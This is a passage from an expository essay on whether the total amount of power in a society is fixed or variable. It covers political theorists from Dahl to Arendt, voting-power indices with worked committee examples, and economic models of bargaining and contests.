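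Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), objected that nobody can judge how powerful a state is without specifying whom it wants to influence and what it wants them to do. Nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them would surely lose. A state that is good at winning wars may be bad at other kinds of influence.

Baldwin also doubted that even bitter enemies have completely opposed interests. Players in a zero-sum game have nothing to negotiate about, so an analyst who saw the Arab-Israeli conflict as such a game could not have predicted or recommended Egyptian President Anwar Sadat's visit to Israel.

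William Riker applied the idea of a fixed total to domestic politics in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He admitted that the participants in a democracy have common advantages, but proposed to ignore these to concentrate on "how to win". That is reasonable in a study of how parties put together a majority, but it can't be evidence that politics offers no common gains, since Riker excluded them from the start. Read adds that the choice makes the rules of democracy seem as given as the referees and sidelines of a football match. In real politics the losing side sometimes rejects the result and starts a civil war, and preventing this takes effort from both sides.

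### How a neutral definition became a contest

Dahl's definition of A's power over B does not require B to be worse off. But to apply it, a researcher has to know what B would have done without A. Political scientists faced this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when they argued about who held power in American communities and whether the country had a ruling elite. Read found that nearly all of them assumed that, if nobody had exercised power, B would have done what B preferred or what was in B's interest. To find power, they therefore looked for people acting against their own preferences or interests.

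Nelson Polsby thought direct conflict came closest to an experimental test of power. Dahl thought one could infer the existence of a ruling elite only if its preferences conflicted with those of other groups and regularly prevailed.

Studying only contested decisions is a sensible way to find out who beats whom, but a poor way to find out whether total power has changed. A town council might carry out 100 projects a year. Everybody agrees on 80 of them, and the other 20 depend on contested votes, of which the shopkeepers win 12 and the trade unions 8. A researcher who studies only the contests will find that each side's wins are the other's losses. If the council then loses the ability to carry out 40 of the agreed projects, the researcher's figures will stay the same, although both groups can now get much less done.

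The method's critics looked for conflict in more places. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that powerful people can also win by keeping an issue from coming to a vote. Steven Lukes added in 1974 that they can shape what other people want, so that nobody complains. He wrote that A exercises power over B when A affects B "in a manner contrary to B's ...".

Read believes this definition practically requires a zero-sum view of power, which is a slight overstatement. The definition makes every exercise of power harmful to somebody, but it doesn't make A's gain equal to B's loss. A landlord who hides a gas leak to save £50 on a repair may kill the tenant. Harm to B's interests is also different from a loss of B's power. The definition does rule out power that helps the person subject to it.

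In 2005 Lukes replaced this definition with a broader one, in which power is an agent's ability to bring about significant effects by furthering its own interests or by affecting other people's, "whether positively or negatively". He kept the harmful kind as a special case and called it domination. Read suggests a reason for the change. People who want to overthrow an oppressor need power over the oppressor and, during the struggle, some power over one another. If power always harms those subject to it, a successful revolt can only replace the old dominators with new ones, and Lukes, who wrote about domination in order to oppose it, could hardly accept that conclusion happily. *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard dissertation, starts from the same worry that if one person's gain in power equals another's loss, liberation for some can only mean oppression for others.

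### Parsons and power as a kind of credit

The most developed argument that total power can vary came from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills had argued that a small, privileged and irresponsible class was gaining more and more of the power in American society. Parsons replied a year later that Mills treated power only as a means for one group to get what it wants by preventing other groups from getting what they want. He thought this ignored where power comes from, since a society has to produce power, like wealth, before anyone can divide it. He defined power as the capacity to mobilise a society's resources for goals to which the public has committed itself.

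In 1963 Parsons developed the comparison by likening the creation of power to bank lending. Suppose savers deposit £1,000 with a bank, which keeps £100 in its vault and lends £900 to a builder. The savers can still spend the £1,000 in their accounts and the builder can spend £900, so people can make payments worth £1,900 on the basis of £1,000 in cash. This works as long as the savers don't all want their money back at once. If the builder uses the loan to put up a useful workshop, the community also becomes richer.

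According to Parsons, citizens do something similar when they trust their leaders. They accept new obligations, such as a tax, because they expect the leaders to use the resulting power for shared goals. The leaders can then commit to far more than they could achieve by force. Suppose a million people owe a new tax, and the government has enough inspectors to pursue 5,000 people who refuse to pay. If only 3,000 refuse, it can pursue all of them, collect from everybody else and promise the money to a dam that will take ten years to build.

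Now suppose a rumour spreads that other people have stopped paying, and 100,000 refuse. The inspectors can deal with only one in 20 of them. Refusing now looks safe, so more people refuse, and work on the dam stops. The government can no longer build it, and no rival has gained the ability to do so. Parsons compared such a collapse to a run on a bank. Banks must be able to force borrowers to repay, and governments must be able to punish tax evaders, but neither could use force against everyone at once.

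Parsons's example of expanding power was the New Deal, in which the American government took on a much larger role in the economy during the 1930s. His example of shrinking power was McCarthyism, the campaign of accusations against supposed communists in the 1950s, which he thought had destroyed some of the trust that government depends on. He thought total power could also stay fixed. When officials and citizens carry on with their routines and nobody creates new power, one person can gain only what another loses, as in an economy without growth.

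Field reads *Leviathan* as describing a similar mechanism. Hobbes's sovereign is no stronger than anyone else, and can punish people only because guards, judges and executioners carry out orders. Each of them obeys because they believe the others will. Anyone who begins to suspect that the others are about to change sides has a reason to do so first. So Hobbes, the philosopher people most often quote in support of a fixed total, also described how power can grow out of people's confidence that others will obey, and disappear when they lose that confidence.

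The comparison with money has a serious weakness, however, because power has no equivalent of money, and so no prices. Baldwin notes that the owner of an oil field can easily sell it and buy a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack cannot exchange that ability for the leadership of the developing world. The lack of prices matters little in a panic that leaves nearly everybody able to do less, but it matters more in a case like the New Deal. An employer who has to follow a new regulation loses some power while the government gains some, and without an exchange rate we cannot tell whether the gain is larger than the loss.

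### Who receives the additional power

Even if Parsons was right that power can grow, Mills may have been right about who was getting it. If power came in units, the total could rise from 100 to 150 while an elite's power rose from 30 to 90 and everyone else's fell from 70 to 60. Read compares Parsons to an economist who can measure a country's total output but has nothing to say about the income of an ordinary household.

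The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's theory to describe the first states, which arose in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and elsewhere from around 3000 BC. He agreed with Parsons that people who cooperate can increase their joint power over nature or over third parties. But he suspected that most inhabitants of these states fared badly. They had become tied to particular territories and social relationships, and could no longer escape their rulers by moving away.

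Whether a ruler's subjects gain or lose power may depend on the kind of power. Suppose 100 farming families each have ten weeks of labour to use as they like in the dry season, and a king forces each of them to spend six of those weeks digging canals. He now commands 600 weeks of labour, enough to do things no family could do alone. If the canals triple what a family can produce in a week, its remaining four weeks yield as much as 12 did before. The family has more power to feed itself but much less autonomy. If the king also takes most of what the canals add to the harvest, it has less of both. Many people might reject even the first arrangement if, as Lammers and colleagues found, they want power mainly for autonomy.

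### Power over each other

Baldwin argued against Gilpin by pointing out that A's ability to get B to do something can increase at the same time as B's ability to get A to do something. Suppose two countries have no dealings, and each has a 10% chance of releasing a certain prisoner whether or not the other asks. After ten years of trade, each depends on the other as a customer, and a hint that trade might stop would raise the chance to 60%. By Dahl's measure, each country's power over the other has gone from 0 to 0.5. Since both figures have risen, power between the two countries has grown, however we weigh one country's power against the other's. Other countries might have lost influence in the meantime, though, so this doesn't settle what has happened to the world's total.

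As each country has gained power over the other, it has also become more exposed to the other and lost autonomy. A government that mostly wanted to be left alone would regard the same ten years as a loss.

*Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* argues that everyone's power can in principle increase, if power means the capacity to carry out one's intentions. It treats scarcity, conflict and the desire for power for its own sake as practical obstacles. That desire may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. Two people who enjoy deciding what others earn could each set the other's pay, and both would get the power they wanted. They would be bound to clash only if each wanted more power than the other, which is close to what Hobbes called glory, or if each refused to have their own pay depend on anyone else.

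### What an election leaves the loser

In a 2010 article, Mark Haugaard argued that democratic rules increase total power by letting the losing side compete again. When two factions fight over a state without rules, the loser may remain subordinate for good, whereas a party that loses an election can win the next one. Both parties therefore have an interest in keeping the rules, and Haugaard concluded that political power is positive-sum for the system as a whole.

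That conclusion needs a further step. Suppose two equally matched parties fight once for ten terms of office and the winner takes them all, as one partner was left in charge of the firm after the quarrel. Each party can expect five terms on average, the same as with elections. Elections divide the terms more evenly and make defeat less frightening, but the total is still ten.

For total power to grow, the rules must also allow governments to do more. The rules may well have this effect, because a party that expects to have its turn has a reason to obey laws it voted against. Suppose each government can carry out 80 of its 100 planned measures per term if its opponents obey the law, but only 40 if they resist. Over the whole period, each party can then expect to carry out 400 measures with elections and 200 without them. How far real oppositions behave like this is an empirical question, and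 the answer surely varies between countries.

It also matters whether the loser has a real chance of winning next time. Read doubts that democracy expands everyone's power when the same people always lose. If 60% of voters belong to one ethnic group, 40% belong to another, and everyone votes along ethnic lines, the smaller group could lose ten elections in a row. Its legal right to compete in the next one would be of very little use.

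### Whether the disagreement is about words

Theorists who hold that total power is fixed rarely deny that people cooperate. In Read's view, they defend the theory by calling the cooperative part of a relationship something other than power, such as influence, exchange or alliance. Bachrach and Baratz, for example, followed Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan in using "power" only where somebody threatens severe sanctions, and called everything else influence.

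These categories are hard to keep apart in practice. Klaus Knorr, who studied the economics of international relations, used the term "nonpower influence" for cases in which one state gives another something valuable and expects nothing in return. Baldwin had never come across foreign aid entirely without strings, and he did not expect to. The United States spent billions of dollars on other countries' economic development, but its policymakers believed that this development would make America safer and richer. A gift is also not always good for the recipient, as when a child is given too many sweets. Baldwin therefore preferred to investigate the effect on the recipient rather than assume it, and he used "power" to cover influence and control as well.

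Even if we rename cooperation and count only coercion as power, the total isn't fixed. Two countries with no long-range weapons can do little to coerce each other. If both build missiles, each can threaten to destroy the other's cities, so both gain coercive power. The total stays fixed only if we also subtract one country's capacity from the other's, as Hobbes did in *The Elements of Law*, or convert both capacities into shares or chances of victory. These relative measures are useful for judging which side would win, but they would mislead somebody who wanted to know how much destruction the two countries could cause.

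Hannah Arendt restricted the word "power" in the opposite direction. For her, power belongs to a group, never to an individual, and exists only while the group acts together. She called it an end in itself, meaning that a shared public life is valuable apart from any policy it produces. Read illustrates this with a voter who supports one candidate and, by voting at all, also helps to keep elections going. Unlike Parsons, Arendt gave individual citizens an important role, because public life is where they can act and show what is distinctive about them.

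In Arendt's account, power is either present or absent, so it makes little sense to ask how much of it there is, although she is often grouped with Parsons as a theorist of variable power. She also described power and violence as opposites, which is hard to reconcile with her own examples. She attributed the success of Vietnamese guerrillas against the American army to their superior power, meaning their organisation, but they used that organisation to fight. She thought that totalitarian rulers turn to terror when they have lost power, but admitted that they still need a "power basis" of secret police and informers. Read observes that Arendt mistakenly excludes conflict from power, just as supporters of the fixed total mistakenly exclude cooperation.

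### Read's requirements for a better theory

Read thinks that nobody has produced a satisfactory theory of variable power. Critics of the idea that total power is fixed usually point out its faults in a few pages, whereas writers who accept it, from Machiavelli onwards, have used it to describe politics in detail. He ends his article with five requirements for an adequate alternative, which the table lists beside the theories already described.

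| What the theory should do | How existing theories compare |
|---|---|
| Cover both conflict and cooperation, including cooperation between rivals | Arendt tries to exclude violence and command |
| Describe unequal, exploitative and violent relationships, without favouring happy outcomes | Parsons allows for coercion and for shrinking power |
| Help to criticise a government as well as defend it | Parsons used his theory to defend American society against Mills |
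| Explain what a change in the total means for individuals, households and classes | Parsons does not explain this |
| Explain whether democratic rules expand power or only redistribute it | Haugaard argues that they expand it |

Under the first requirement, Read warns against confusing benefits with power. A slaveholder who feeds his slaves well serves a shared interest, since they want to eat and he wants them fit to work. But he alone decides whether they eat, so the food doesn't show that they have any power. Likewise, larger harvests would be a poor sign of the farming families' power if the king could take the crops whenever he liked.

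The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet. Read rejects the idea that power grows only when everybody gains some or at least nobody loses any, because taking even a little power from a tyrant would fail this test. He also rejects looking only at the total, since a few people might receive all of the increase. He leaves open what standard should fall between these extremes.

Counting winners and losers isn't enough, because a change that gave 51 people slightly more say and enslaved the other 49 would count as a net gain. A better test would have to consider how much power each person gains or loses, and since power has no prices, somebody would have to decide how much each kind matters. They might decide that a peasant's freedom to leave his village matters more than a minister's authority over one more department, but that would be a moral judgment rather than a measurement.

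## Measures of power in game theory and what they add up to

Game theorists have mostly measured power in committees, where everybody is trying to influence the same decisions, as in the two partners' firm. The number of votes a committee member holds is a poor guide to their power. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes, and where a proposal needs more than half to pass. Any two members can pass a proposal and none can pass one alone, so the smallest member has exactly the same opportunities as the largest, despite having less than a third as many votes.

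An index of voting power expresses such opportunities as a number. A committee's total power is fixed under some of the best-known indices and varies under others, because their inventors were trying to measure different things.

### A committee of three

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each vote yes or no on a motion, so there are eight possible patterns of votes. A member is *decisive* in a pattern if changing their vote would change the result.

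The *raw Banzhaf measure*, which takes its name from the lawyer John Banzhaf, is the share of the other members' voting patterns in which a member is decisive. For a committee of *n* people, it is

(patterns of the others' votes in which the member is decisive) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

Ben and Cara can vote in four ways between them. Under majority rule, Ann is decisive when they disagree, which happens in two of the four, so her value is 1/2. If motions need unanimity, she is decisive only when both vote yes, so her value is 1/4. Ben and Cara have the same values as Ann, so the three add up to 1.5 under majority rule and 0.75 under unanimity.

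This total is the average number of decisive members if every pattern is equally likely. Under majority rule, six of the eight patterns are two-to-one splits, in which both members of the winning pair are decisive. In the other two, everyone votes the same way and nobody is decisive. That makes 12 decisive votes in eight patterns, or 1.5 on average. Since several members can be decisive at once, or none, the total need not stay the same when the rules change.

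The *normalised Banzhaf index* divides each member's raw value by the total, so the results always add up to 1. Ann, Ben and Cara each get 1/3 under both rules.

The *Shapley-Shubik index*, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, also adds up to 1, but for a different reason. Imagine that the members declare their support for a motion one at a time. The *pivotal* member is the one whose support completes the required number. A member's index is

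(orders in which the member is pivotal) ÷ *n*!

where *n*! is the number of orders in which *n* people can line up, which is six for three people. The second person to declare is pivotal under majority rule, and the third under unanimity. Ann comes second in two of the six orders and third in two, so her index is 1/3 either way. Every order has exactly one pivotal member, so the total is 1 under any rule whatever.

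Coleman's *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) also measures the power of the whole body. The body's *power to act* is the share of all voting patterns in which a motion passes. With three voters, this is four in eight under majority rule and one in eight under unanimity. Coleman separates a member's power to prevent action, which is the chance of being decisive when a motion passes, from the power to initiate action, which is the chance of being decisive when a motion fails.

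| Measure | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Banzhaf, each member | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Raw Banzhaf, total | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Normalised Banzhaf, each member | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Shubik, each member | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power of the committee to act | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Power to prevent action, each member | 1/2 | 1 |
| Power to initiate action, each member | 1/2 | 1/7 |

Under unanimity, no motion passes without Ann, so her power to prevent action is 1. Seven voting patterns end in failure, and she could change the result only in the one where she alone votes no, so her power to initiate action is 1/7. Moving from majority rule to unanimity therefore doubles each member's power to prevent action and cuts each member's power to initiate it by more than two thirds. Whether the members have gained or lost power depends on which measure we use.

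It also depends on what they want power for. Somebody with a strong aversion to interference from others might prefer unanimity, while somebody with plans to carry out would prefer majority rule. But a veto protects Ann only against change, and if she hates the present arrangements, Ben's veto can keep them in place.

Coleman applied his measure to the United Nations Security Council and found that its original rules left it almost unable to act, and that enlarging it reduced its power to act further. Until the mid-1960s, a resolution needed seven votes out of eleven, including those of all five permanent members. It now needs nine out of fifteen, with the same condition. If every abstention counts as a no, resolutions pass in 2.8% of possible voting patterns under the old rule and 2.6% under the new one. The true figures are higher because a permanent member's abstention does not block a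 resolution, which researchers on voting power overlooked for decades.

### Influence or a share of a prize

The Shapley-Shubik index came from a branch of game theory that studies how a group might divide what its members can earn together. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, argue that this origin caused a long confusion. Shapley assumed that a winning coalition gains a fixed prize, and wrote of voting games that "the acquisition of power is the payoff". The index estimates each voter's expected share of that prize. The raw Banzhaf measure estimates a voter's influence over whether motions pass, and this influence does not have to be divided among the voters.

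Coleman objected that committees seldom divide spoils and usually decide whether to take an action that has consequences of its own. If a council bans dumping waste in a river, councillors who voted against the ban can swim in the cleaner river too. The idea of a prize fits better when three parties are dividing ten ministries, but there the fixed quantity is the number of ministries.

According to Felsenthal and Machover, the psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose published essentially the raw Banzhaf measure in 1946, before Shapley and Shubik published theirs, but almost everyone forgot it. Researchers then got used to thinking of voting power as a share. When Banzhaf's measure appeared, his followers normalised it, and many inferred that a voter whose share had fallen had lost power.

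Felsenthal and Machover give an example in which this inference fails. Suppose a fourth person, Dev, attends the committee's meetings without a vote, and motions need the support of all three members. The committee then gives Dev a vote but still requires three votes to pass a motion. Ann is now decisive whenever exactly two of the other three vote yes, which happens in three of their eight patterns. Her raw value rises from 1/4 to 3/8, as do Ben's and Cara's, and Dev's rises from 0 to 3/8. The total doubles from 0.75 to 1.5, and each original member's share drops from 1/3 to 1/4 even though their influence has grown.

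By this measure, sharing power has made everyone more powerful. But none of the original members can block a motion alone any more, and their power to prevent action has fallen from 1 to 3/5. The raw Banzhaf measure can rise despite this loss because it combines the power to block motions with the power to pass them.

Taking votes from someone else can also raise the total. In another of Felsenthal and Machover's examples, one voter has six votes, another has five, five more have one each, and a motion needs 11 votes to pass. If the largest voter takes over one of the single votes, its raw value rises from 33/64 to 34/64, but its share falls slightly, from 47.8% to 47.2%. The influence of each of the four remaining small voters doubles, from 1/64 to 2/64, because the largest voter now needs three other small voters instead of four to reach 10 votes, one short of passing. Felsenthal and Machover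 once thought that this drop in share discredited the Banzhaf index. Three years later they concluded that the mistake was treating a share as an amount of power.

This dispute usually doesn't matter if the only question is which member of a committee has more power. Napel notes that the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices always rank voters in the same order when each voter has a weight and a proposal needs a required total to pass. The Shapley-Shubik index is still widely used, and *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes it as a key tool for analysing who controls companies. But it can't show whether a reform has raised or lowered total power, because its values always add up to 1.

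### Votes without preferences

Both indices ignore what the voters want. The Banzhaf measure treats all voting patterns as equally likely, as if each voter tossed their own coin. Napel defends this as a way to judge rules before anyone knows which issues will come up, and accepts that it may be little help in predicting a particular vote. Coleman said much the same of his own measures.

The assumption can change the total a lot. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara agree about everything, and like half of the motions they see. Under majority rule, none of them is decisive, because the other two votes always settle the matter, so their total power is 0. Under unanimity, each is decisive whenever they all vote yes, which is half the time, so the total is 1.5. Unanimity therefore gives the higher total here, whereas majority rule did with coin tosses.

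Yet these three get what they want on every motion under either rule. Felsenthal and Machover describe how the political theorist Brian Barry separated the two things in 1980, by dividing a voter's success into luck and decisiveness. With coin tosses, a voter ends up on the winning side with probability

1/2 + (raw Banzhaf value) ÷ 2

which is 3/4 for each of our three under majority rule and 5/8 under unanimity. The half is luck, in Barry's sense, because the result would have gone the voter's way even if the voter had no influence. When the three always agree under majority rule, all of their success is luck. People who want power only for what it gets them should be quite happy with that. It would frustrate someone with an intrinsic preference for power over others, who would be in a group where nobody has any.

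Theorists disagree about whether a measure of power should take other people's preferences into account. If Ann, Ben and Cara decide by majority rule, and Ben and Cara always vote together, Ann is never decisive, even though a measure that ignores preferences gives her a value of 1/2. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) therefore takes the others' preferences as given, to measure real rather than formal power. The political scientist Keith Dowding takes the opposite view, arguing in a passage that appears in *power and luck* (2012) that an actor's decisiveness and luck vary with what others want, while "an actor's power remains the same".

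The two approaches can fit together. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) starts from a measure of influence for one particular set of preferences. Averaging this measure over possible sets of preferences gives the classical indices, and the index depends on how likely each set is. The average is the right figure for drafting a constitution, but the wrong one for finding out who is running the committee this year.

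### What it costs to have one's way

Unlike voting, most ways of influencing people have a cost. The economist John Harsanyi (1962) argued in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining games* that an adequate measure of power must include the cost to A of acquiring or using the power and the cost to B of refusing, as well as how far A can change B's behaviour. He called the cost to B the *strength* of A's power. *Interpersonal Power*, an encyclopedia entry, lists both costs alongside the *amount* of power, which Dahl's *M* measures as the change in the probability that B complies.

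Dahl's professor threatened to fail Jones for not reading a book. If the professor can fail a student by ticking a box, he can make the same threat to every student he teaches. A colleague who must write a long report and attend an appeal for each failed student might have the same *M* over Jones but rarely use that power. The strength of the professor's power depends on what failing would do to Jones. If Jones would lose his degree, the professor could probably make him read ten books. If he could retake the course in September, even one book may be too much to demand.

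Two people's power over each other can rise together on this account, as Baldwin argued of states. Suppose a café starts buying a little bread from a bakery. If either ended the arrangement, the other would lose £50 a month. When either hints that it might do so, the chance that the other will agree to a new delivery time rises from 20% to 30%. Five years later, each would lose £1,000 a month, and the same hint raises the chance from 20% to 80%. The amount of power each has over the other has grown from 0.1 to 0.6, and its strength from £50 to £1,000.

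Harsanyi's other quantity has risen too. A bakery that stops deliveries to punish the café now loses £1,000 a month itself. Each business can hurt the other far more than before, but only by hurting itself, which may make the threat hard to believe. So the two have gained a good deal of power over each other, but *M* alone leaves out what using it would cost them. Harsanyi developed a separate measure of strength for cases like this, where both sides can apply pressure, and a companion paper extended the idea to groups in which everyone has some power over everyone else.

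*Power Processes in Bargaining* proposes that the more total power there is in a relationship, the more the parties use conciliatory tactics and the less they use hostile ones, and that unequal power has the opposite effect. The article is theoretical, though it draws support from research on dependence and mutual deterrence. If both propositions are right, a change that gives the café slightly more power and the bakery much more could make their dealings either friendlier or more hostile.

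### Shares and amounts in bargaining

If we define bargaining power as each side's share of the gains, it can look constant-sum for the same reason that the Shapley-Shubik index does.

Suppose a farmer can sell through a supermarket or a village shop. The supermarket deal produces £100 of profit, of which he gets 30%, and the shop deal produces £40, of which he gets half. Measured by share, he has more bargaining power with the shop, but he earns £20 there and £30 with the supermarket. If he chooses the shop anyway, he gives up £10 for something other than money, perhaps freedom from the supermarket's inspectors or the pleasure of dealing with somebody no stronger than himself.

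The effort to get a larger share can also reduce the total. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), two people dividing a sum of money each choose how tough to be, and greater toughness always raises the risk that they reach no agreement. If the two are alike, the only equilibrium is an equal split. If they are dividing £100, for example, and their toughness creates a one-in-five chance of no deal, each can expect £40 rather than £50. A measure based only on their shares would not capture the £20 they lose between them on average.

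A measure of power can produce a constant sum even when cooperation creates large gains. *The Power of a Coalition* proposes a way to calculate the power of any group of players from information about their bargaining abilities, moral codes and expectations. According to its abstract, in terms of this power, "every game becomes a constant-sum game". A researcher who used this measure would find a fixed total in both a price war and a barn-raising, and would learn nothing about either from that result.

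### Influence as a weight in someone's choices

De Luca measures influence by how much one player's preferences count in another's choices. An *F-game* is an ordinary game with these weights added. If player 2 has a positive influence *f* over player 1, then player 1 no longer tries to maximise her own payoff, *u*₁, but the mixture

*U*₁ = *fU*₂ + (1 − *f*)*u*₁

where *U*₂ is whatever player 2 is trying to maximise. At *f* = 0 she is free of influence, and as *f* approaches 1 she becomes a near-perfect servant. The weight can also be negative, in which case she acts to harm player 2.

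In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a player who cooperates instead of defecting always loses 1 and gives the other player 5. Let *c* be the weight she puts on the other player's payoff and 1 − *c* the weight on her own. Cooperating is worth more to her if

5*c* > 1 − *c*

which means that *c* must be more than 1/6. Mutual defection therefore stops being an equilibrium as soon as either player's weight passes that point. If both weights do, the players end up at −1 each instead of −5.

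The threshold applies to the weight on the other player's original payoff, which De Luca calls *colonization* to distinguish it from the influence *f*. The two differ when the influence is mutual, because each player then cares about an aim that partly consists of her own payoff. If each has an influence of 1/2 over the other, each puts a weight of only 1/3 on the other's payoff. The weight reaches 1/6 when their mutual influence is 1/5.

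In this model, influence over any one person is limited because the absolute values of the weights in her choices, including the weight on her own payoff, add up to 1. Two people who compete to influence player 1 are therefore in a constant-sum struggle. But player 2's choices have a separate set of weights, so both players can gain a lot of influence over each other at once, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma this makes both better off. If only player 1 is influenced, she cooperates while player 2 defects, and her payoff falls to −6.

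De Luca also describes a landowner who hires four peasants. The hourly wage is 20 minus the total hours they work, and no peasant will work for less than 1 an hour. A peasant's payoff is what he earns above that minimum, and the landowner's payoff is the number of hours worked. A peasant who submits puts a weight of 0.8 on the landowner's payoff. De Luca's formulas then give these results:

| Who submits | Total hours | Wage | Payoff of each peasant who submits | Payoff of each other peasant |
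|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15.2 | 4.8 | – | 14.4 |
| One peasant | 16.0 | 4.0 | 21.0 | 9.0 |
| All four | 18.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | – |

A single peasant gains by submitting, because he works much longer hours while the others cut theirs. But when all four submit, each is far poorer. The landowner's power over the peasants grows as they submit, without the landowner having to threaten anyone.

The weight *f* does not always look like power, however. A baby's comfort carries enormous weight in its mother's choices, and De Luca calls the quantity "influence/sympathy". He therefore defines *potential power* separately, as the extent to which A's attitude to B could change B's welfare. In his example, God can save or damn a man and is indifferent between the two, while the man can do nothing. God's choice changes only if the man's wishes carry some weight with God, so any influence that matters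 runs from the man to God, but God has all the potential power. The buyers in the Power Game were in a position similar to God's. They paid for potential power over player B, and many had no particular wish to use it to help or harm B.

The most serious objection to De Luca's numbers is that they depend on the units. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten leaves an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma unchanged, but in an F-game the other player's cooperation is now worth 50 instead of 5, so the threshold for her weight drops from 1/6 to 1/51. The problem is worse in the landowner's case, because his payoff is in hours and the peasants' payoffs are in money. If each hour counted for four units instead of one, a single peasant who submitted with the same weight of 0.8 would get 10.0, less than the 14.4 he had when free. Without an agreed way to compare the players' payoffs, we cannot use the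 model to determine whether a player gains by submitting.

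## Contests for power and the taste for relative standing

An index of voting power takes the votes as given, but people usually have to spend time and money to get votes, offices or territory, and the losers don't get theirs back. Economists call such a struggle a *contest*. Even when the prize is fixed, how much the players have left in total depends on how much they spend trying to win it.

### What a fixed prize costs

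In the economist Gordon Tullock's standard model, a player's chance of winning equals her share of everything the players spend. Suppose Ann and Ben compete for a post worth 100 to each of them. If Ann spends 30 and Ben spends 10, Ann has a 75% chance. If she spends *x* and he spends *y*, she can expect a net gain of

100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

Spending slightly more makes sense for Ann as long as each extra unit adds more than one unit to the first term. Each extra unit adds 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)², so she should stop when

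100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1

Ben's condition is the same with *x* and *y* swapped, and both can hold only if the two spend equal amounts. Setting *y* equal to *x* gives 100/(4*x*) = 1, so each spends 25. Each then has an even chance of the post and expects 50 − 25 = 25. A coin toss would have given them the same chances and an expected 50 each, so the two campaigns together wasted 50, half the value of the prize.

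Ben can't do better by holding back alone. If he cut his spending to 16, his chance of winning would fall to 39% and he would expect to gain 23 instead of 25. The contest is therefore collectively self-defeating in Parfit's sense, at least for people who want the money.

By the same calculation, each of *n* equal players spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*², so together they use up (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. Ten players spend 9 each, or 90 in total, and each expects a net gain of 1.

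The loss also depends on how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a formula for contests in which that chance depends on spending raised to some power. If the power is two, a player who spends twice as much as a rival is four times as likely to win, and two players are enough for total spending to equal the value of the prize. The loss can also depend on timing. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), a small number of players can together spend almost the full value of the prize if they spend one after another rather than at once, though with only two players the order makes no difference.

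*The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* sets out two competing views from the 1970s on whether players could spend more in total than the prize is worth. Richard Posner held that total spending equals the prize, because newcomers keep joining as long as there is a profit to make. Tullock thought it could exceed the prize if spending was decisive enough. But a player who expects to lose money can spend nothing, so people who want only the prize won't overspend on average unless they make mistakes. Regular overspending therefore suggests error or some motive besides the prize.

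This spending doesn't count as a loss if it does some good elsewhere. Athletes who train harder entertain the crowd, employees competing for a promotion may get more work done, and a bribe makes an official richer. The model fits attack advertisements and duplicated armies better.

### Producing or fighting

In Tullock's model, the prize stays the same size however hard people fight over it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied situations in which people divide their effort between producing goods and fighting over them, so more fighting also shrinks the prize.

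Suppose a rich side has 100 units of resources and a poor side has 60. Each unit can go into production or into fighting. The two sides then divide their total output in proportion to how much each put into fighting. In equilibrium, each puts 40 into fighting. That leaves 60 and 20 for production, and they split the resulting 80 equally, so each gets 40. Without fighting, the rich side would have kept 100 and the poor side 60.

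In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) gave that name to the tendency of poorer or smaller combatants to improve their position relative to richer or larger ones. He explains that they have good reason to put relatively more of their resources into conflict. In the example, the poor side uses two thirds of its resources to fight, and the rich side only 40%. Both sides fight over the same pool of goods, and an extra unit of fighting captures as much of it for one as for the other. The rich side has more resources to produce with, but it has to share whatever it produces.

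The poor side still ends up with less than it would have had in peace, 40 instead of 60. A wide enough gap changes this. If the rich side has 140 units and the poor side has 20, the poor side puts all 20 into fighting and the rich side puts in about 37. The poor side then gets roughly 37, nearly twice what it could have produced in peace, although the total drops from 160 to 103. In this version of the model, fighting leaves a side better off than peace whenever it has less than a third of its rival's resources. A side that starts with very little can therefore sensibly choose a negative-sum struggle even if it has no love of power.

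Hirshleifer added that the rich side gains relative to the poor side if conflict is decisive enough. In the example with 100 and 60, the sides still end up equal if their shares depend on the cube of what they put into fighting. With the sixth power, the poor side runs out of resources for fighting, and the rich side takes about 66% of the output, slightly more than the 62.5% of resources it started with. Hirshleifer suggested that the paradox explains why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor, which would be hard to understand if the rich could always use their wealth to win.

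### Taking without a fight

Fighting uses up resources in both models, so neither can show whether coercion would do any damage without fighting. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, removed the fighting. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger person can take anything from a weaker one without using up any resources. Each person can consume only a limited amount. An equilibrium is a division of goods in which nobody wants anything they could take from someone weaker.

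In their simplest example, there are as many houses as people, and each person can use one. The strongest takes her favourite, the next strongest takes his favourite of those left, and so on. The result is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other division would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. A division that did so would have to leave the strongest person in her house, since any other house would be worse for her. The second strongest already has his favourite of the rest, so he would have to keep his too, and the same reasoning applies to everyone after him.

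Economists often praise competitive markets for being efficient in this sense. Rubinstein describes the article as a rhetorical exercise meant to expose the message this praise conveys to students, not to recommend the jungle. He also defends the assumption that taking uses up no resources. If both sides know who would win, the weaker can give way without resistance, and societies often have rituals that help people recognise relative strength and avoid a fight.

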